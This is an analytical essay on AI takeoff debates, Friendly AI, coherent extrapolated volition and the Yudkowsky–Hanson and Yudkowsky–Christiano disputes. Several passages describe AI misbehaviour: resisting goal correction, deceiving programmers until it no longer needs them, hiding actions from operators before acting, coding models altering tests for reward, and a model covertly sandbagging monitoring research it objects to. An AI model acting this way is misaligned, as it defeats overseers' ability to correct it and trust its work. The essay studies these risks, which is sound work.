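The chimpanzee comparison fits the relation between AI and people much better. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person cannot install an improved algorithm in a biological brain. Even if many AIs shared their improvements freely, he wrote, humans would be like a country that could adopt none of the new technologies. His warning therefore does not depend on one project pulling ahead of the others.

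Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what gave humans their advantage over other species. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky credited the architecture of the human brain and said no other species could compete without it. Hanson credited the culture that humans had accumulated since they acquired language. He thought the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people with better brains who were isolated in a forest. In a 2024 debate he again called culture humanity's superpower, noting that large brains had existed for half a million years before progress became rapid.

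Both conditions seem necessary, since apes with access to human culture do not learn engineering, and people without that culture remained hunters for a very long time. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that culture, so Hanson's isolated group is a poor model for it. But in human evolution a whole species pulled ahead over many thousands of years, and its members copied one another, so it is not an example of one individual outgrowing all the rest.

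### How much a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let a project achieve complete world domination. Whether the leading project gets one depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts many years, several projects are likely to go through it together. If it lasts months, either could happen.

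Bostrom looked at earlier technology races to judge how far ahead the leading project might be. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union launched a satellite only about four months before the United States. A lead of a few months could be decisive in a fast takeoff but would matter little in a slow one.

A simple formula illustrates why. Suppose that two projects follow the same exponential curve, one of them some time behind the other, and that neither copies from the other. The leader's advantage is then

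advantage = 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The table is an illustration and not a forecast. It shows how many times as capable the leader is as its nearest rival.

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.06 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | about 8,000 |

The last row uses roughly the pace that Hanson thought a new growth mode might reach. So even on his figures, a fast takeoff would give the leader a very large advantage unless improvements spread to other projects. With capability doubling every month, a six-month lead is an advantage of 64 times, but if leaks and imitation cut the lead to one month, the advantage falls to 2 times.

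A project could also be far ahead of its nearest rival but weaker than everyone else combined. If it started with a thousandth of the world's capabilities, it would need about ten doublings to match the rest, even if the rest made no progress. That would take ten months if its capabilities doubled every month, or ten years if they doubled every year. Others might use the time to respond. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and people noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public for longer than that, but Soviet spies learned a great deal about it.

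A leader might also decline to use its advantage, a possibility covered by Sandberg's last condition. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom argued that an AI might show less restraint, because human leaders fear large losses and need others' support, while an AI might have goals that always favour more resources and face no internal opposition. This is a reasonable answer to Nielsen, but it applies only if the AI has such goals. The nuclear case is also weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and could not have disarmed the Soviet Union safely.

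### The leaders in late 2026

No AI developer has a decisive strategic advantage in December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models near the frontier. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind.

The gaps between leading projects are modest. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.6 times as long. On the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 21 percent. The best score has doubled about every three months since October 2025, so the gap amounts to about three months of progress. This estimate is rough because scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100 percent, and because the comparison leaves out OpenAI's later model,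 GPT-6.2 Astra.

A larger lead in one dangerous skill did not produce dominance either. In "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. Two months later, it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards.

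The rough parity among leading AI developers is closer to what Hanson described than to one system pulling far ahead of the rest. Methods have spread, and the leaders depend on customers, investors and chip makers. In 2024 Hanson still held that it is hard for small parts of the world to grow much faster than the whole. But he had imagined a large community of developers, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. Yudkowsky's prediction also concerned a later stage, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI, so parity before that stage does not refute it.

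Public models give an incomplete picture of the race. Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. A company that did so would resemble UberTool more closely, because rivals could no longer rent its best system or train on its answers. Since both companies have such models, the report does not show that either is far ahead of the other. Outsiders cannot measure the gap between them or tell how quickly the hidden models are improving.

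## Friendly AI as the answer to a single superintelligence

Yudkowsky expected one self-improving AI to far surpass everyone else, and its goals to determine what happened to humanity. In the late 1990s he concluded that people should build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, and trusted it to discover what was good. From 2001 he drew the opposite conclusion, that its makers had to give it the right goals before it began to improve itself. The Singularity Institute based its research programme on that idea.

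### Trusting a superintelligence to find the good

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He did not know what the ultimate good was, so he aimed for greater intelligence as a step towards it. He argued that superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good, more likely to act on it, and better able to bring it about. If there were a rational objection to their existence, he expected them to think of it too and change course or shut down.

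He called programming an AI with arbitrary goals a "hideously bad idea" because the words in an imposed goal can change meaning as the AI rewrites itself. If an AI ordered to serve humans came to count robots as humans, the order would fail and the AI would keep going. He thought goals based only on logic would be safer, because if the reasoning went wrong, the goals would lose their support and the AI would stop.

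All this assumed that moral questions have true answers. If morality depends on the observer instead, Yudkowsky wrote, he could be "suicidally wrong". Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the argument he had used in 1997 to dismiss that risk. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it does not, every outcome has a utility of zero. With p as the probability that life has a meaning, the case for building a superintelligence is

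expected gain = p × (gain if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

Only the first term can affect the decision. Humans had failed for thousands of years to discover the meaning, so he concluded that they needed a superintelligence to find it.

The list of possibilities is incomplete. Yudkowsky later saw that he had treated "right" as something that would compel any mind that understood it. But human survival might matter a great deal to humans even if no argument could make an arbitrary machine care about it. That possibility adds a third term to the calculation, which does not cancel and is negative if the machine kills everyone.

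### From contingency plan to programme

He changed his mind slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of his posts from 2008, he recalls that Friendly AI began as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. This fallback let him admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, without giving up hope for the singularity. In September 2000 he set out to write a short paper on Friendly AI. By the time he announced it in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), it was more than twice as long as the rest of the work it belonged to.

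Yudkowsky had by then dropped a 1999 plan for an open-source AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute had the money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising that he did not yet know how to do it and had to stop. He wrote that a person could do everything they were supposed to do and nature could still kill them. He wrote these accounts years later and warned that he did not fully trust his memory. The 1998 comment confirms what he used to believe, but his own accounts are the only evidence for the order in which his doubts arose.

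In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "Friendly AI" for AI systems that can make real-world plans and that act to benefit humans without harming them. He assumed that such systems might quickly improve far beyond the human level, so he ruled out safeguards that rely on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he did not count on anyone being able to confine it by force.

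Yudkowsky kept his old distrust of fixed commands. He thought an ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what was right. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and ignore its programmers' party loyalties. The example works because the parties share an aim, and Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting real dispute that people had argued entirely on such terms.

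### Coherent extrapolated volition

His next proposal was meant to cover disputes of every kind. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would fulfill his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

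It is much harder to work out Fred's volition if he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how a superintelligence should behave. He would need years of study to answer, and by the end he might hold opinions that he would reject today. Yudkowsky described three ways in which such an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread:** the result depends on chance, or on things nobody can predict.
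- **Muddle:** the person's wishes conflict, as when someone would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they did not.
- **Distance:** the result is hard to explain to the person as they are now.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies the procedure to all of humanity. The AI estimates what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. It acts only where the results agree. Strength of feeling counts as well as numbers, so a firm, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

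The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might justify the AI in stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not in urging them to fill their lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

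A proposal on this scale makes sense mainly for a singleton. A company that sells one AI system among many has to satisfy its customers and obey the law, but it can leave politics to work out what humanity would want on reflection. Yudkowsky needed an answer for everyone because he expected one system to be powerful enough to impose its answer on everyone.

Nobody has shown that people's considered wishes would agree on much. Those wishes may also depend on the order in which a person learns things, since someone who studies economics before scripture could end up with different values than if they had studied scripture first. Yudkowsky described the procedure itself only as "something complicated". He thought choosing a goal was not the hardest part of the work, and compared arguing about it to planning the victory party before a revolution. In his view, the designers' intentions would not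 affect the outcome until someone could specify any goal without accidentally wiping out humanity.

### Why good goals would not come by default

The case for solving the problem in advance combines four claims. One is that intelligence does not determine goals, which Bostrom had illustrated in 1998 with a superintelligence whose only goal is to make park benches. According to Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom later formalised this claim as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an artificial agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent. Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. A program that predicts the results of its actions and picks the highest-scoring action can use the same predictions whether the score counts benches or healthy people. The claim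 that intelligence does not determine goals undermines Yudkowsky's plan of 1998, but it does not show which goals engineers are likely to produce.

Another claim is that most goals lead to some of the same dangerous behaviour. Goertzel's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* summarises a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that almost any advanced AI will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its goals. For example, an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. It would also judge any change of goal by its present goal, and changing would mean calculating fewer digits. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

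The third is that human values are too complex to state briefly, so a simple substitute will go wrong when a powerful AI pursues it. Yudkowsky gave two examples in 2004. With enough power, an AI whose goal is to have people press its reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward, and an AI that has learned to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

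These three claims would describe an ordinary engineering problem if people could correct their mistakes. Suppose each new design independently has a one in ten chance of being safe. If people survive and notice every failure, 22 attempts give them a 90 percent chance of at least one safe design. If the first failure is fatal, their chance stays at 10 percent. The fourth claim, that a runaway loop leaves no time for a second attempt, is why Yudkowsky insisted on a solution before anyone built the machine.

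### Hibbard's smiling humans

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky said that such an AI would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that any society able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser at least as accurate as a human, which tiny pictures would not fool.

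In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) answered with a story he had never been able to trace to a source. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classifies every photograph they held back from training. It then fails the Pentagon's own tests, because all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Training examples fit many concepts besides the intended one. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. An AI that has seen only smiles, frowns, cats and boats has no example showing how to classify a molecular smiley face.

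Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about recognition. The counting argument implies that no program could learn to tell cats from dogs, but neural networks do, because they are more likely to learn some concepts than others, and these are often the ones humans use. Today's language models can also explain why Hibbard would not want a galaxy of smiley faces.

Yudkowsky's better objection was that even an AI with a flawless concept of a human smile could produce the most smiles by freezing people's faces into smiles. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test. One reader of the post added that the few smiles it earned during testing would hardly matter to it, and that it would behave well mainly to deceive the programmers until it no longer needed them. In 2004 Hibbard revised his plan so that people's expressed agreement would help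 define happiness, but Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI could manufacture that agreement too.

### Goertzel's objections and his nanny

Ben Goertzel criticised the Institute as someone who had worked with it. He led OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the Institute helped to fund in 2008. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, responded to readers who had told him that building AGI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everyone. He could not find a clear written argument for this view, so he assembled one:

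1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for the real ones.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

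Goertzel found the first premise plausible but doubted the others. Human values have changed many times and seemed to him fairly robust, and he expected the path to a system capable of a hard takeoff to be somewhat gradual. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but said that showing a danger is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

He conceded too much on the first premise. Engineers do not pick minds at random, so the proportion of friendly minds among all possible minds is weak evidence of what they will build. He also conceded too little on the second premise. The variety of human values is not reassuring, because everyone who has held them had a human brain, and the difficulty is getting anything like those values into a machine without one.

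Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof about a program applies to the real world only if the physics behind it is right, and that nobody can define "Friendliness" precisely enough to prove anything about it. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and use the resulting theory to decide what to do next. AI companies have proceeded in roughly this way. The method works if early systems are too weak to do great harm and similar enough to later ones for some of the findings to apply. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff denies at least one of these conditions.

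Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, raised a practical difficulty in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that a group that tries to solve Friendliness before building AGI takes on a harder problem with fewer permitted methods, so someone else will probably build AGI first, and the group's work will then have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a module to add to a finished AI, since doing the right thing "is the AI", and that a rival's haste did not make the problem easier. Both points seem correct, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's programme, because its research could matter only if the Institute won the race or if the winners could use what it found.

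Goertzel himself mainly feared that people would misuse powerful technology, and this led him to a proposal that also needs a singleton. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Its built-in goals would strongly inhibit it from changing them, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

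He argued that this was much easier than Friendly AI because the nanny would not have to keep its goals stable through radical self-improvement. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute thought instead that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. The list of goals supports their view, because the nanny has to extrapolate people's wishes to judge what they would oppose if they knew more, and this is the first component of coherent extrapolated volition.

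Goertzel dismissed the fear that the nanny might make itself a dictator, arguing that a system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. This is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, and it applies equally to mistaken goals. Goertzel proposed requiring the nanny to stay open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but he admitted that it might misunderstand this requirement too. He also thought that Omohundro's other drives applied only to an AI competing with rivals of similar power, but a machine calculating pi would benefit from more computers even without competitors.

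### Loosemore's intelligent machine

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, rejected the disaster scenarios themselves, such as one in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* calls the whole class of scenarios logically incoherent because they require a machine that is intelligent enough to overpower humanity but misreads a simple instruction, despite everything it knows about people. Loosemore expected such a machine to detect the fault in its own design at once and correct it.

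Defenders of Friendly AI answered that a machine may know exactly what its programmers meant and still act on the goal they actually gave it. The programmers cannot leave correcting that goal to the finished superintelligence, because an earlier and less capable version must have goals that lead it to want the correction. Building a machine that treats a conflict between its plan and its makers' wishes as an error already requires solving a good part of the problem.

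Loosemore did notice a common gap in the stories, which usually assume that engineers write down a fixed goal at the start and that an intelligence then develops around it. Language models instead acquire an understanding of people from text before further training shapes their behavior. Developers can therefore use a model's understanding of what people mean when they train it to follow instructions. This makes gross misreadings less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the model will act on what it understands.

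### Hanson on law and property

Hanson thought the discussion put too much weight on values. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care that the inhabitants are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". If the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their investments even though they would no longer run the world.

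The argument depends on humans and robots using the same law. A robot that wants to keep its own property has a reason to oppose the seizure of human property if that seizure would weaken the law that protects robots. If robots can exclude humans from that law with little harm to themselves, humans lose this protection. Real retirees also have votes, relatives and governments behind them. The argument also doesn't apply to a singleton, which has no equals and so needs no law to keep the peace with them. Hanson and Yudkowsky gave different advice largely because they expected different futures.

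### Without a hard takeoff or a single winner

The four claims behind Friendly AI depend to very different degrees on the scenario that produced them.

| Claim | If the takeoff is gradual | If several systems share power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not determine goals | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Most goals favour self-protection and resources | Still true, but people have longer to respond | Rivals may restrain one another or compete for what humans own |
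| Human values are hard to specify | Developers can correct the errors they notice | Errors may differ between systems, unless all developers use the same methods |
| There is no second attempt | Mostly fails | Weaker, since one bad system need not decide everything |

If the last claim is dropped, developers don't need a complete theory of human values before building anything. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, rather than systems that pursue their own long-term goals as hard as they can. A slight error in the values of a goal-pursuing system could be disastrous, but an instruction-following system can tolerate much more error if its motivation to reject rogue behaviour is reliable. This target is more modest than coherent extrapolated volition and leaves people in charge, so the result also depends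 on who gives the instructions.

A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to fix an AI only if they notice its failures. An AI that behaves well because it expects a test, as in the reader's objection to Hibbard, could go uncorrected through years of slow progress. Several competing systems would not help much if the same training methods had given them all the same hidden fault.

### How trained models behave

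The behaviour of today's AI models is relevant to several of these arguments. AI companies train models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they want. The resulting models mostly do what users ask, and are very different from a mind chosen at random from all possible minds. Their remaining failures are less strange than filling a galaxy with smiley faces, but some are serious.

Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests. Coding models sometimes earn that reward by altering the tests or by writing code that handles only the tested cases, which is a small version of Yudkowsky's reward button. This behavior also counts against Loosemore's confidence that a capable system will correct itself when its plan conflicts with what people obviously want, since a model that can write the program can usually also infer that the user wanted one that works.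 It offers Omohundro little support, because a model can cheat on a test without protecting itself or gathering resources.

A better grasp of what people want would not prevent every failure. Suppose researchers ask a model to teach other models to evade monitoring, so that they can improve the monitors. If the model has been trained to have moral views and objects to the work, it could refuse openly, or it could secretly do the work badly on purpose. Loosemore's argument does not apply to the second case, because the model understood the request. Giving a machine moral views instead of simple obedience therefore carries a risk, since a model that acts on them covertly could undermine the research meant to keep it safe.

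When developers catch a model tampering with tests, they can still change how they train the next one, so for now they get further attempts. But they have to notice the problem first. A programmer who reads the code can see that a model has altered a test, whereas deliberately poor work may look just like an honest failure.

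## Gradual takeoff

A gradual takeoff gives developers more chances to catch a faulty system. Max More made an early case for expecting one in his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, where he wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that machines would reach the human level or that progress would then speed up, but he did not think it would speed up enough to count as a break in history.

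### More's Surge and Vinge's reply

Max More questioned the assumption that human-level AI leads quickly and almost automatically to superintelligence. Faster hardware would make a human-level mind run faster, but people can already match one such mind by dividing a problem among many researchers. A few fast minds would change little. Millions working together would bring impressive improvements, but he thought a large rise in the quality of intelligence might still take years, decades or even centuries.

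Max More also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, an idea he thought came more easily to computer scientists than to economists. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would still work at their old pace. It would speed up the whole economy a little, but would spend much of its time waiting for the rest. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to become more productive. He allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced robots and nanotechnology arrived before the superintelligence did.

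More's point about slow partners has held up better than his point about numbers. Software is easy to copy, so a company that can run one human-level mind can soon run as many as its computers can hold. But a million copies still have to wait for a clinical trial or a building permit, at least until machines have their own factories and supply chains.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made a similar objection in mathematical terms. He wrote that a "simple resistive term" removes any singularity, and that such a term is always present in the real world. His first claim holds only if the resistance eventually grows faster than whatever drives the growth. The equation dy/dt = y² reaches infinity at a definite time. Adding resistance proportional to y gives dy/dt = y² − cy, which still reaches infinity if y starts above c. If the resistance is instead proportional to y³,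 the equation becomes dy/dt = y² − cy³, and y levels off at 1/c.

Vinge expected much of the friction to disappear. He thought new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that owners would have to scrap even very expensive old systems, and that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure. He still expected a very fast transition, but told More that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He also named two signs that the singularity was really developing. Leading research groups would no longer be short of scientists and engineers, and unemployment caused by technology would persist, whereas earlier technology had only moved jobs to new sectors.

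### Moravec's robots and Kurzweil's merger

Hans Moravec described a soft takeoff in his book *Robot*, which came out around the time of the symposium. He expected four generations of robots, about a decade apart, with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and, by about 2040, a human. People would live and work with each generation before the next arrived. In Vinge's summary, humans of the old kind end up with the Earth, while machines compete ruthlessly everywhere else. Vinge objected that even if the most capable minds prefer to live elsewhere, "second and third rate superhumans" might remain where people live. Any such division therefore needs someone strong enough to enforce the boundary.

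In Kurzweil's version there is no boundary between people and the superintelligence, because people become part of it. He expected microscopic machines in the brain's blood vessels to connect the brain to computers, so that the artificial part of each person's mind would grow while the biological part stayed the same. If the artificial part started at 1 percent of the biological part and doubled every year, it would catch up in less than seven years and be more than a thousand times as large after seventeen. The person would experience this as a series of modest upgrades.

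By the same arithmetic, the biological part contributes only a thousandth of the total after seventeen years, so a competitor could leave it out and lose almost nothing. The merger also requires a connection to the brain that nobody has built, whereas AI systems have advanced without one. More likewise thought superintelligence would most likely come from integrating people with machines. So far, though, people use AI much as they use other software, by typing or talking to it.

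### Four meanings of "gradual"

People who call a takeoff gradual may mean any of four things:

- It takes a long time by the calendar.
- Capability grows continuously, without sudden jumps.
- Many companies and countries take part, and none gets far ahead.
- Economic output shows large effects before superintelligence arrives.

Max More expected all four, but they don't have to occur together. Hanson's new growth mode would spread across the economy and show up in economic output, yet it could take over within a few years. A secret project might improve its system smoothly for a decade without affecting output.

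A continuous takeoff is especially easy to confuse with a long one. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. He was discussing Tom Davidson's model, which predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. According to *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because useful early systems attract investment and help with research, which can bring later systems forward.

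The confusion affects policy. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during the takeoff is worth more than a year before it, so giving up time now to gain time later is worthwhile. Researchers can learn more about dangerous systems once they have some to study, but hurrying is certain to shorten the time before takeoff, and it adds time later only if it slows the takeoff.

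### Christiano's definition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave the best-known definition of a slow takeoff in his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Similarly, he expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year. At today's rate of about 3 percent, doubling takes roughly 24 years. The definition therefore requires a period of growth far faster than any the world economy has experienced, but that growth need not last. The following invented example barely meets the definition.

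| Year | Growth during the year | World output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 110 |
| 2 | 16% | 128 |
| 3 | 22% | 156 |
| 4 | 29% | 201 |
| 5 | 100% | 402 |

This takeoff counts as slow because output doubles over years 1 to 4 before it doubles in a single year, year 5. A government that took office at the end of year 0 for a five-year term would start with an ordinary economy and end with one that had doubled in the past year. The definition doesn't limit how fast output can grow after that.

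Christiano's definition can also classify a long process as fast. Suppose the law kept AI out of most work for thirty years while the systems steadily improved, and then lawmakers dropped the restrictions. Output might double within a year without first having doubled over four years, even though everyone had three decades of warning. The definition tests whether large economic effects come before enormous ones, which is the fourth meaning of "gradual", so it is a poor measure of how long people have to prepare.

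### The dispute of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a hostile running commentary on the post, then argued with Christiano for several hours in a chat. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the commentary and the chat as a transcript.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds a very intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already worth a great deal. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expected that AI would at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research, and might double it again six months later and once more three months after that. He asked why machines should overtake human researchers only when they can double their abilities in ten seconds, rather than when they work about as fast as humans.

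Yudkowsky replied that a prototype with 95 percent of the technology may have far less than 10 percent of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier machines, for example, were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He also argued that smooth progress in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, because they would catch it, but once it can hide everything, it has a reason to act. This argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if Christiano's forecasts of smooth progress are all correct.

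His comparison with nuclear reactors is less convincing. He wrote that a reactor behaves very differently if each neutron leads on average to 1.001 new ones instead of 0.999. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has grown about 22,000-fold and the second has almost died out, but after 100 generations they differ by only about 20 percent. A process that has just crossed the threshold grows slowly per generation, so it is sudden only if the generations are very short. Alexander objects in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that AI research has no equivalent of lost neutrons, since a discovery does not disappear when nobody follows it up.

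Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about why humans achieved so much more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky took the gap as proof that a small change in design can unlock a huge range of abilities. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused, whereas companies will try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage. Alexander compares evolution to a company that has excellent products but no sales department. Opening one would sharply increase its sales, but few companies that care about profit would have gone without one. Yudkowsky doubted that companies search so thoroughly for improvements. He thought the decisive prototype might come from a neglected part of a rich field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane had.

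Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Christiano also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI in AI research and then one day started to.

They found it difficult to turn their disagreement into bets, because both expected fairly ordinary growth for years and disagreed mainly about the end. But they also disagreed about a few things that people could observe sooner.

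| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Steady improvement, with revenue doubling yearly from under $10 million | Neither stagnation nor a leap would greatly surprise him | Steady improvement, with much faster revenue growth |
| Investment in AI | Trillions of dollars in total before the end | A world with trillions in AI investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
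| Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips | Would lose ground to other AI-related companies | No prediction | Gained a great deal of ground |
| World economic growth | Very likely to reach 10 percent in some year before the end | On trend until the end | About 3 percent |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Under 8 percent likely | Over 16 percent likely | AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025 |

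Christiano was right about the general course of coding assistants. He expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and companies released them in that order. At the pace he guessed, one such product would have earned at most about $160 million in 2025, but Anthropic announced that December that its tool Claude Code had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion. He was wrong about Nvidia. Its share price rose about ninefold between the debate and October 2025, while that of TSMC, the chip manufacturer he offered as a comparison, rose about two and a half times.

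The Olympiad forecast became a formal bet in early 2022. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed that if an AI won gold, observers should double the weight they give Yudkowsky's opinion relative to his own, because Yudkowsky's forecast of 16 percent was twice Christiano's 8 percent. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, although some readers were unsure whether this met the bet's exact terms.

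The result shows that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress, but it is poor evidence of a jump, because DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold the year before. Mathematics also has little of the friction More described, since a proof needs no laboratory, customers or permits. Fast progress there is therefore a poor guide to how fast the economy will change.

### Normal technology or a gentle singularity

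The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took More's argument about slow institutions much further in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them, and changing organisations to benefit from them. Each stage has its own pace, and people set the pace of the later ones. Factories needed decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. The essay cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In slides about the work, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and advises governments to strengthen society's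 resilience and help the technology spread.

This is a good account of how existing organisations adopt new tools. It is weakest for AI research, where the users also make the tools and can change their methods within weeks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then that it is normal. The objection is sound, because the speed of adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. A machine that outthinks people would be abnormal even if they were slow to use it.

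In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), described gradual change using older terms for a sudden break. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and expected people to adapt as wonders became routine. He predicted systems that could produce novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027.

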